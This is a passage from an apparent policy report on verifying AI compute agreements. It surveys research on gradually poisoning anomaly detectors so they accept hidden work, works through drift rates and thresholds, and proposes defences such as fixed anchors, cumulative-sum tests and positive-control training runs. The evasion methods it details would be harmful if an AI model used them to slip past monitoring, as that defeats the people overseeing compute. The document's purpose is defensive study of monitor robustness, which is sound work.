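In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how fast a very simple detector can drift. The detector takes the mean of n reference points, flags anything further than a distance r from that mean, and relearns from every point it accepts. In the worst case, each new point lies exactly r from the current mean, in the direction of the work the host wants to hide. The detector accepts the point, and the mean and boundary both move in that direction.

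Suppose the detector keeps all its past points. The first shaped point joins n others, so it moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i shaped points,

shift = r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r ln(1 + i/n).

Because of the logarithm, the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to Nelson and Joseph (2006) and call it surprisingly optimistic. But a detector that gives old data so much weight also adapts very slowly to honest change.

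Practical detectors therefore tend to keep a fixed number of points. If each new point replaces one at the current mean, every step has the same size, r/n, and

shift = ir/n.

The effort needed to move the mean now grows only in proportion to the distance moved. The table gives the time needed to move it by 3r for a fit set the size of Kimpson's, which has 680 five-second windows. After that shift, the detector would accept work 4r from the original mean.

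| What happens to old windows | Shaped windows for a shift of 3r | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| The detector keeps them all | About 13,000 | 18 hours |
| Each new window replaces one at the current mean | 2,040 | 2.8 hours |
| Each new window replaces the oldest | About 1,135 | 1.6 hours |

Kloft and Laskov treat dropping the oldest point as essentially equivalent to dropping one at the mean. The last row extends their calculation and suggests that dropping the oldest point is somewhat worse, because at first each shaped point replaces one still near the original centre.

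They also tested a rule that drops the stored point most similar to the new one, which one might expect to preserve variety. Using 250 real web requests as reference data, they tried to make the detector accept 20 kinds of attack on a web server. None of the attacks required replacing more than 35% of the reference points.

These times do not carry over directly to Kimpson's detector, which has no mean or radius. They also assume that the monitor relearns after every window and that the host shapes every window. Updating less often would slow the drift in calendar time. The average of any batch of accepted points lies within r of the current mean, so one update can move the mean by at most r. A verifier who updates monthly therefore has at least three months before the mean shifts by 3r, however much data the host shapes.

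Automatic relearning also handles legitimate changes badly. A facility often switches to a new model all at once, and if the new readings fall outside the boundary, the monitor flags them and excludes them from the update. The baseline therefore never adjusts to the new work, even though a host could move it any distance by changing the readings gradually.

### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

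The first detailed experiments concerned internet traffic. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) used recordings from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. The recordings measured traffic on each of 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. The detector learned the four main patterns in how traffic rose and fell together across the links, then flagged traffic that did not fit them.

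The researchers imagined an attacker who controlled one site and planned to flood a target with traffic. In the week before, the attacker added junk traffic along the same route so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. It missed 8% when the junk raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 4%, and 24% when the increase was 10%. The junk traffic worked best when the attacker added more of it at times when the site was already busy.

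The researchers then spread the poisoning over several weeks, a method they called *Boiling Frog*. The attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after increasing traffic volume by only 5% a week for three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a related paper, reports that the gradual method needed much less junk traffic than a short attack and only moderately more time.

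In these tests, described in Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), each week the researchers removed everything the current detector flagged and trained the next detector on what was left. Nelson compared four schedules, in which the junk traffic grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two faster schedules greatly increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice.

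Letting the detector learn more than four patterns did not help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence that changes how the detector learns. The original detector looks for the patterns with the largest standard deviation, which a few extreme readings can inflate. ANTIDOTE measures spread by the median distance from the median, and also sets its alarm threshold from medians. In Nelson's one-week tests, 10% junk traffic made the original detector much less accurate but reduced ANTIDOTE's accuracy only slightly. The two performed about equally well on clean data.

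ANTIDOTE suits a network where the attacker controls one of 12 sites and most of the traffic is honest. Like other robust statistics, it offers little protection against a host that can shape all the readings.

In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) found the same weakness in systems that estimate the delay between computers on the internet. They used gradual changes to defeat the filters that earlier researchers had added to remove unusual reports, and concluded that outlier detection alone could not secure such systems.

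### A reversal on industrial detectors

Results from industrial plants were at first more encouraging. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested an autoencoder that monitored a small water-treatment plant. They assumed an attacker could falsify sensor readings, for example by reporting a low water level so that a tank overflowed. The attacker first fed in milder false readings so that the detector would learn to treat them as normal, but the detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm. The poisoning failed for all ten of the relevant attacks in the plant's data set.

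A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported successful poisoning of the same general type of detector, on both artificial and real data. The 2022 study was broader, covering seven attacks on the water-treatment plant, two other water systems and a simulated chemical plant.

In that study, Kravchik and colleagues gave each water-treatment detector only the three or four signals most relevant to one attack. Their simpler method moved the false readings part of the way towards the planned attack, retrained the detector and repeated, taking a smaller step whenever a larger one would have raised an alarm. It concealed all seven attacks from detectors that examined two readings at a time, and six of the seven when they examined 10, 20 or 30. Each successful case took at most 39 poisoned sequences.

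The alarm threshold strongly affected how well poisoning worked. At the usual setting, one or two poisoned sequences were enough to hide the two attacks that changed the readings gradually. Halving the threshold made poisoning harder and often defeated it. The researchers found that they could have cut the threshold to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms, so the usual setting was looser than honest operation required.

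The chemical plant was a harder target because its controllers responded to every false reading and disturbed other measurements. The researchers had to train one model to predict those responses and another to predict when the plant would shut down. They still poisoned the detector for all four planned attacks, using between four and 11 poisoned samples. The alarms disappeared in three cases and fell from 349 to 71 in the fourth, where they came only just before the plant shut down.

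One promising defence was to run two detectors together. On artificial data, hiding one attack took eight poisoned samples when the detector examined two readings at a time, and five when it examined 22. Hiding it from both detectors at once took 62. In all 70 tests, poison designed for an autoencoder also failed to hide attacks from a different type of neural network, although it brought that network considerably closer to missing them. A second detector therefore makes gradual poisoning harder, but a state with months to do it might still succeed.

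These experiments differ from the treaty case in two ways. The attackers falsified sensor readings, while a compute host would have to change the actual work that an accurate sensor measures. But a host that mixes a little more training into its serving each month gets the results of that training as it goes, whereas someone attacking an industrial plant gains nothing from the poisoning until the final attack.

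Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a malware classifier paired with a drift detector, a program meant to recognise when the classifier has gone out of date. The system sends the 500 most unfamiliar new samples to a human, so malware had to be classified as harmless and also stay out of those 500. Poisoning the training data could achieve both, though adding more poisoned samples sometimes made it less successful because the drift detector learned to separate them from ordinary software. The system retrained only once, so the results do not show how it would handle slow drift, but they suggest that a verifier should not rely on a program that retrains itself to decide when the baseline needs attention.

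No published study has tested gradual poisoning on a monitor of AI computing. Kimpson added training workloads to the reference data all at once. That test measured the damage from a corrupted baseline, but not how easily a host could corrupt the baseline through updates.

### Keeping the first baseline as an anchor

No published proposal gives a full update procedure for a compute monitor. Scher and Thiergart suggest return visits by inspectors, and Kloft and Laskov suggest reverting to a safe version of the detector when something goes wrong. The rest of the procedure below is extrapolation.

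The verifier should keep the first witnessed recordings, and the detector fitted to them, as a fixed *anchor*, and compare every proposed baseline with both the anchor and the previous baseline. In the invented example, a host could raise its average power by 15 watts a month and pass every comparison with the month before. If the verifier also requires the average to stay within 19 watts of the original 500, the second increase fails because it brings the average to 530 watts.

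The total limit must be below the shift at which the monitor would begin to accept training. In the example, training draws 560 watts and the threshold is 19 watts, so that shift is 41 watts, which leaves a comfortable margin. Kimpson's detector had a much narrower margin, so a verifier using a similar detector could allow very little change without a new recording.

Kloft and Laskov propose another check, based on false alarms. As poisoning moves the boundary, some honest data fall outside it. If the false-alarm rate passes a set limit, the system stops learning and reloads a safe version. In their web experiments, the detector initially flagged about 0.1% of honest requests, and they judged 0.5% a reasonable limit.

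A host that controls all the permitted work could avoid those alarms by shifting the work whenever the boundary moves. The verifier can prevent this by running each updated detector on the stored anchor recordings, which the host can no longer change. In the example, a single 15-watt step would leave 40% of the anchor's readings outside the new boundary.

The anchor can also restrict the updates directly. Kloft and Laskov prove that if shaped points make up a share ν of new data, and honest points stay centred on the original mean, the expected shift never exceeds

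r × ν/(1 − ν),

however long the poisoning continues. For one of their web attacks, the formula predicted that an attacker would need to control 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

A verifier cannot assume that most of the host's new data are honest, but it can fill a fixed share of every update with windows from the anchor. If half the windows come from the anchor, ν is at most 50% and the mean can move by no more than r. If only a quarter do, the limit rises to 3r. The baseline also follows only part of any honest change, so this method suits slow variation in existing work but not the arrival of a new model.

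### Adding up small changes

A limit on total change does nothing until the baseline reaches it. A *cumulative-sum test* can detect a steady drift earlier by adding up small daily differences. Let m be the anchor's average and x_t the average on day t. The test starts at zero and calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k).

The allowance, k, is a difference small enough to ignore. Days above m + k increase the sum, and lower days reduce it, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a chosen level, h. A second sum, with the signs reversed, tracks downward drift.

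Suppose daily averages in the example normally vary around 500 watts with a standard deviation of 4 watts, and the verifier sets k at 2 watts and h at 20. If the host raises its power use by half a watt a day, or 15 watts a month, the sum passes 20 on about day 13, when the average has risen by 6.5 watts. A limit of 19 watts on the total change would not catch the same drift until day 39.

The sum cannot fall below zero, so a host cannot build up credit during a long period of permitted work, although it can with the daily test that multiplies evidence. The host can still keep its power use just under 2 watts above the anchor for years, but the shift will not grow.

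If the daily averages are independent and follow a normal distribution, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 470 days for the two sums together. That is tolerable for one machine, but separate tests on 1,000 machines would produce about two false alarms a day. Raising h to 40 watts would reduce the rate across all 1,000 machines to about one every ten weeks. The test would then take about 20 days, instead of ten, to detect a sudden, lasting rise of 4 watts.

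Real averages are unlikely to be independent, because a busy week or a heatwave affects several days in a row. The verifier should therefore choose k and h using witnessed recordings from many different days. Comparing readings from the same workload would remove most of the effect of changing demand. To account for seasonal effects, the verifier could install its own thermometer and compare hot days with witnessed recordings made in similar weather. Until it has a full year of recordings, it will have to allow more variation or investigate more false alarms.

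A host could change the pattern of its work while keeping average power constant. A fuller test would run each day's permitted work through the original anchor detector and add up the changes in its scores. It would also be sensible to keep a separate sum for each of the most important features, because a single score can stay level while several features change.

### Tying updates to declared changes

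Many honest changes have a date. A host switches to a new model on a particular day, or installs a software update overnight. An agreement could therefore forbid routine relearning and allow a new baseline only when the host declares a specific change. The procedure might run as follows:

1. The host gives notice of the change, names the affected machines and supplies the new code for review.
2. The verifier runs the new work on its own chips, where it has them, to estimate what the readings should look like.
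3. Inspectors make a new witnessed recording on the host's machines.
4. The verifier fits the new baseline and checks that readings changed on the declared date, and only on the declared machines.
5. The new recording becomes the anchor for that workload, and the verifier deletes the old workload from the baseline once the host stops running it.

A witnessed workload can differ greatly from the one before it, because the verifier's confidence comes from knowing what ran during the recording. The limit on total change applies to unwitnessed drift. If the host could set a new anchor from its own recordings, it could begin another 19-watt drift each time, and the limit would no longer cap the total change.

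Without the deletions, a host that declared a new model every few months would collect more and more ways to disguise training. The deletions would still allow the host to keep an older model in reserve, but it would have to run the model in front of inspectors again before returning it to service.

A slow change that no declaration explains is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove cheating. It can also happen because fans wear out, dust collects in cooling systems, or users begin sending longer prompts. The host should be able to point to maintenance records or changes in demand, and the verifier can re-execute a sample of the work to see whether the explanation fits.

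### What an honest host has to pay

| Safeguard | What it is meant to stop | Cost to an honest host |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | Comparing each baseline only with the last | Long-term storage of detailed recordings |
| Limit on total change | Many small steps in one direction | Less freedom to tune systems without notice |
| Cumulative-sum test | Steady drift below the limit | Investigations of false alarms |
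| Updates for declared changes only | Drift that passes for ordinary variation | Advance notice of new models and software |
| New witnessed recording | Corrupted data in an update | Inspectors on site and delayed launches |

The recordings are likely to take the most time. If a facility serves five models and replaces each of them three times a year, it would need 15 new recordings. At three days each, inspectors would be on site for 45 days a year. The host could instead group its changes into four releases a year, and inspectors could record all the new models in a release during one three-day visit. They would then be on site for only 12 days a year, but a finished model might wait almost three months before serving users.

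A provisional period would reduce the delay by letting the host start the new model on a few designated machines before inspectors arrived. Until then, the verifier would expect alarms on those machines and rely on re-execution. The monitor would provide little protection there, so the agreement would need to limit the number of machines and the length of the period. Under a similar rule, the host could install urgent security fixes at once and declare them within a day.

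A state that objects to frequent visits could let the verifier make new recordings in a trusted cluster instead. Or it could keep the same models and software for longer, which would reduce the number of visits but leave the state running older systems.

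## Testing the calibrated monitor with known training runs

After each calibration or update, the verifier needs to know whether the monitor can still detect training. Weeks without an alarm do not establish this, because the host may be honest or may have corrupted the baseline so that the monitor misses its training. Kimpson's silently failing monitor, for example, was as quiet during decode as the working one. The verifier can distinguish these cases with a *positive control*, which is a run of known prohibited work used to check that the monitor raises an alarm.

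### Why one kind of control is not enough

Kimpson used ordinary, undisguised training as a control. Unfamiliar idle time had made one monitor so insensitive that it flagged only 0.17% of this training, or about five of 2,905 windows. A single control run would therefore have exposed the fault.

The monitor with 18 windows of training in its threshold set missed the unthrottled run, but it would have passed the same control because it still flagged at least 99.66% of ordinary training.

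If a monitor flags a control, its threshold must be below that control's score. This doesn't show whether the monitor would flag work with lower scores. Kimpson therefore concludes that a control must be as close to the reference data as the hidden work it represents.

Which runs are hardest to detect depends partly on how closely they resemble permitted work, but it can also change if the data used to fit the monitor includes training.

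| Corruption | Ordinary training flagged | Unthrottled run flagged | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time in the threshold set only | 0.17% | None | Either |
| 18 training windows in the threshold set | At least 99.66% | None | Unthrottled run |
| 50 training windows in the fit set | No full fine-tuning, all LoRA | Still a median of 35% with 500 windows | Full fine-tuning |

A verifier who tested the detector in the last row with only the most heavily disguised control might well have approved it. The controls therefore need to include each ordinary kind of training as well as the most heavily disguised ones.

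Anomaly detectors were meant to spare the verifier from having to imagine how a host might disguise training. The verifier can fit the detector without doing this, but has to do it when choosing the known training runs to use as controls. Missing a control proves that the monitor is faulty, but detecting every control shows only that it can catch the disguises someone thought to include.

### From easy controls to hard ones

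Rahman and Tajdari built 20 families of disguised training, which could supply many of the controls. One family dilutes training with 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as much inference, which gives a scale of difficulty. A training batch takes about three times as much arithmetic as an inference batch of the same size, so with N inference batches for each training batch, training accounts for about 3/(3 + N) of the arithmetic.

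| Inference batches per training batch | Share of computing spent on training | Time to finish the same training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1.7 times as long |
| 5 | 38% | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 23% | 4.3 times |
| 20 | 13% | 7.7 times |

These shares are estimates that assume equal batch sizes. The verifier can use them to estimate how much training a host could hide when the monitor misses a control. If the monitor detects the control at 10 batches but misses it at 20, a host could train undetected at about 13% of full speed, and a 60-day run would take about 460 days. A host with many spare chips might accept that delay. The controls should also include diluted LoRA, because it reduced detection most in earlier studies and Kimpson's recordings contain no examples of it.

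### Running the controls

The controls should run on the host's chips. A recording of hidden training from the verifier's own machine might set off the alarm only because the machine is different, and the verifier would then wrongly conclude that the monitor had detected training.

The rest of the plan can follow a model from nuclear security. *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends finding the weakest spot in each stretch of fence and the approach most likely to get through it, such as crawling or jumping. Testers should try that approach most often and test the stretches in random order, so that differences between mornings and afternoons don't distort the comparison.

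At a data centre, the monitor is probably weakest on machines with a busy, varied serving load. Inspectors would choose machines and times at random and start each control while the machine is serving users, without telling the analysts who read the alarms. The host will notice that a control has started and could lighten the serving load to make the training easier to detect, so inspectors should compare the serving rate before and during the control.

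A known training run should count as detected only if the alarm was off before the run began. Otherwise, a monitor whose alarm is always on would pass every test. For the same reason, the verifier also has to test permitted work.

| Test run | Correct response | What the wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Known training | Alarm | A raised threshold, or training in the fit set |
| New recording of a calibrated workload | No alarm | Too little reference data, or a change in the work |
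| Permitted workload left out of calibration | Alarm | A raised threshold |

The last row follows from Kimpson's advice to test with held-out permitted workloads as well as held-out attacks, since a raised threshold can hide both. A verifier can leave one permitted workload out of a trial calibration, check that the monitor raises an alarm on it, then add it and calibrate again. This needs no training, so a host may accept it more readily. But the test is crude if the omitted workload is very unlike the others, because the monitor would still flag it even if the threshold were slightly raised.

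Inspectors should also run every workload on the host's list before they approve the monitor. An alarm would reveal a workload that they forgot to record, but getting no alarm is reassuring only for workloads that they did record.

### What the host must allow

The host has to let a rival's inspectors run a training program on machines that hold its own models. It may fear that the program will steal secrets, disrupt its service or break the agreement's ban on training.

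Theft is the most serious of these concerns. To guard against it, inspectors could use a public model and public data, and the host could read the program and run it without network access. But a host that knew exactly which controls to expect could try to corrupt the baseline so that the monitor detected only those controls. It would be safer if the host reviewed a large library of programs in advance and inspectors picked from it on the day. The verifier should also keep the individual results private, since a list of missed controls would show the host how to hide training.

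The disruption should be small. A set of 145 five-minute controls takes about 12 hours of machine time. At an A100's peak speed, the set would use about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/700 of the 10^22 FLOP approval threshold in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

An agreement that bans all training would need an exemption for the test runs, but these runs do not have to produce a trained model. Inspectors could use runs that discard every update, as long as the host could not list the same kind of run as permitted work. Kimpson's detector also flagged runs of this kind.

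Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as deployable today but labour-intensive. It also cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice inspections with monitoring designed to detect active deception. The framework's creators considered that level not yet feasible.

If the agreement makes controls compulsory, the verifier can investigate a refusal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, cites denial of access it is entitled to as an example of a possible anomaly. Another example is an operator's failure to follow agreed measurement standards or sampling methods.

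### How many controls to run

If a monitor detects each control independently with probability p, the chance that it detects all n controls is pⁿ. A monitor with a 90% detection rate would detect all the controls in a set of 28 5.2% of the time, and in a set of 29 only 4.7% of the time. Detecting 29 out of 29 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the detection rate is at least 90%.

| Detection rate to show | Controls needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
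|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The NRC draft has the same goal of 90% detection with 95% confidence and requires 30 detections in 30 attempts. After a miss, testers may continue and accept 39 detections out of 40 or 48 out of 50. By exact calculation, those results give only about 92% and 89% confidence. The extra attempts give a weak system another chance, so one that detects exactly 90% of intruders would pass at least 9% of the time. An AI verifier should set the number of controls and permitted misses before testing starts.

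The result applies only to the mixture of controls tested. If 29 controls are split among five disguises, each disguise is tested about six times, and detecting all six shows only that the monitor catches at least 61% of runs disguised that way. Showing a detection rate of at least 90% for every disguise takes 29 controls per disguise, or 145 in all.

Each run counts as one control, however many windows it contains. Windows from the same run share a program, a machine and the conditions of the day, so if the monitor detects one of them it will probably detect the next. Kimpson's sound detector flagged all 170 windows of the unthrottled run. That would imply a detection rate of at least 98% for such runs if the windows were independent, but as one success in one attempt it implies only a rate of at least 5%.

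Kimpson allowed for this by resampling whole runs to estimate uncertainty when there were at least three runs, and Rahman and Tajdari did so by never splitting a run between the data for fitting a classifier and the data for testing it. Controls also need to be run on different days and machines, because 29 short runs on one chip in one afternoon would share whatever was unusual about that afternoon.

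*Operational Guidelines for Use of Radiation Portal Monitors in Nuclear Facilities* recommends testing the equipment first under the most challenging conditions, then checking it daily with a source that should set it off. For a compute monitor, inspectors could run the full set of controls after each calibration and a single surprise control each week. The weekly controls could not replace the full set, since 29 of them would take almost seven months and the host might change its models in that time. But they would limit how long a fault could go unnoticed. If a control failed, the verifier would have to treat the time since the last successful one as unmonitored.

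### A blind test of the whole procedure

Controls test a finished monitor. To find out whether inspectors can recognise a corrupted baseline in the first place, researchers could run a blind exercise:

1. An organiser decides by coin toss whether each baseline will be honest or corrupted, and seals the record.
2. One team plays the host. It operates the machines, knows the verifier's procedure and prepares each baseline as instructed. The honest cases include innocent complications, such as a software update or erratic demand.
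3. Another team plays the verifier. It can witness recordings, re-execute work and run controls, and then has to accept or reject each baseline.
4. The host team tries to train secretly under every corrupted baseline that the verifiers accepted.
5. The organiser opens the record and counts the corrupted baselines accepted, the honest ones rejected and the hidden training that went undetected.

The test needs honest baselines as well as corrupted ones, because verifiers who rejected everything would catch every cheat. It would take 29 of each, all judged correctly, to show that the verifiers reject at least 90% of corrupted baselines and accept at least 90% of honest ones, each with 95% confidence. Even ten corrupted baselines, all rejected, would show a rejection rate of at least 74% with the same confidence. Several host teams should take part, since one team may keep repeating the same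 idea.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such an exercise for a compute monitor. The closest is a five-round contest in which Rahman and Tajdari played both sides, alternately designing disguises and improving the classifier. The disguises targeted a fitted classifier, not the data used to fit it. Kimpson corrupted the reference data, but knew which sets were corrupted and did not have to decide whether to accept them.

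### What an alarm establishes

An anomaly detector's alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, so even a monitor that passes every test cannot prove a violation. Kimpson found that hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all scored in the same narrow range, so a higher score is not stronger evidence of training.

The IAEA defines an anomaly as an "unusual observable condition which might result from diversion of nuclear material" or from misuse of items under safeguards. The term also covers problems that prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion about a state. Unreported changes to a facility's operating conditions can qualify if they matter for safeguards. An undeclared change of model would be a close equivalent at a data centre.

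The IAEA first classes anything that needs clarification or follow-up as an *implementation issue*. It then judges whether the issue is a possible anomaly by its effect on the agency's ability to reach a conclusion. According to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, anomalies normally have innocent causes, and follow-up is meant to determine how significant they are.

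A compute verifier would need a similar process because false alarms could be very common. At the rate Kimpson measured, which is based on a single false alarm, 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 an hour. The verifier could first run a workload classifier on the flagged windows. Kimpson's classifier did not flag the undeclared non-AI work that kept the anomaly detector in alarm, so a classifier could help inspectors decide what to examine first. They could then ask the host for an explanation and re-execute the work declared for that time. An alarm that was still unexplained would justify closer inspection, but the verifier would need other evidence before accusing the host of training a model.

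### The calibration certificate

Anyone interpreting an alarm, or a long period without one, needs to know how reliable the monitor is. The verifier could record this in a certificate for each calibration. No published proposal specifies such a certificate, so the entries below are extrapolated and use invented figures for a threshold set of 360 windows.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of each recording | Threshold set: host's chips, six sessions on six days. Fit set: the same chips, plus matching groups from the host's archive |
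| Share witnessed | 356 of 360 threshold windows; 70% of the fit set |
| Contamination tolerated | The threshold fails if 18 of its 360 windows are training. Tests on copies of the fit set found that 50 added windows hid full fine-tuning |
| Controls passed | 29 of 29 for each of five kinds of training; diluted training detected at 10 inference batches per training batch, missed at 20 |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the host changes the model, software or chips, or the monitor fails a control |

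The witnessed share and the tolerated contamination should be reported together. In the example, inspectors could not account for four threshold windows, fewer than the 18 needed to defeat the threshold. If they had been unable to account for 20, the certificate could not have ruled out a blinded monitor, however few alarms the monitor raised.

The verifier can use the false-alarm rate to calculate the threshold set's tolerance, but it has to measure the fit set's tolerance. To do this, it can add known training to copies of the data, as Kimpson did, and repeat the controls until one fails. The result is an upper limit, because a host that chose its training windows carefully might need fewer of them to make a control fail.
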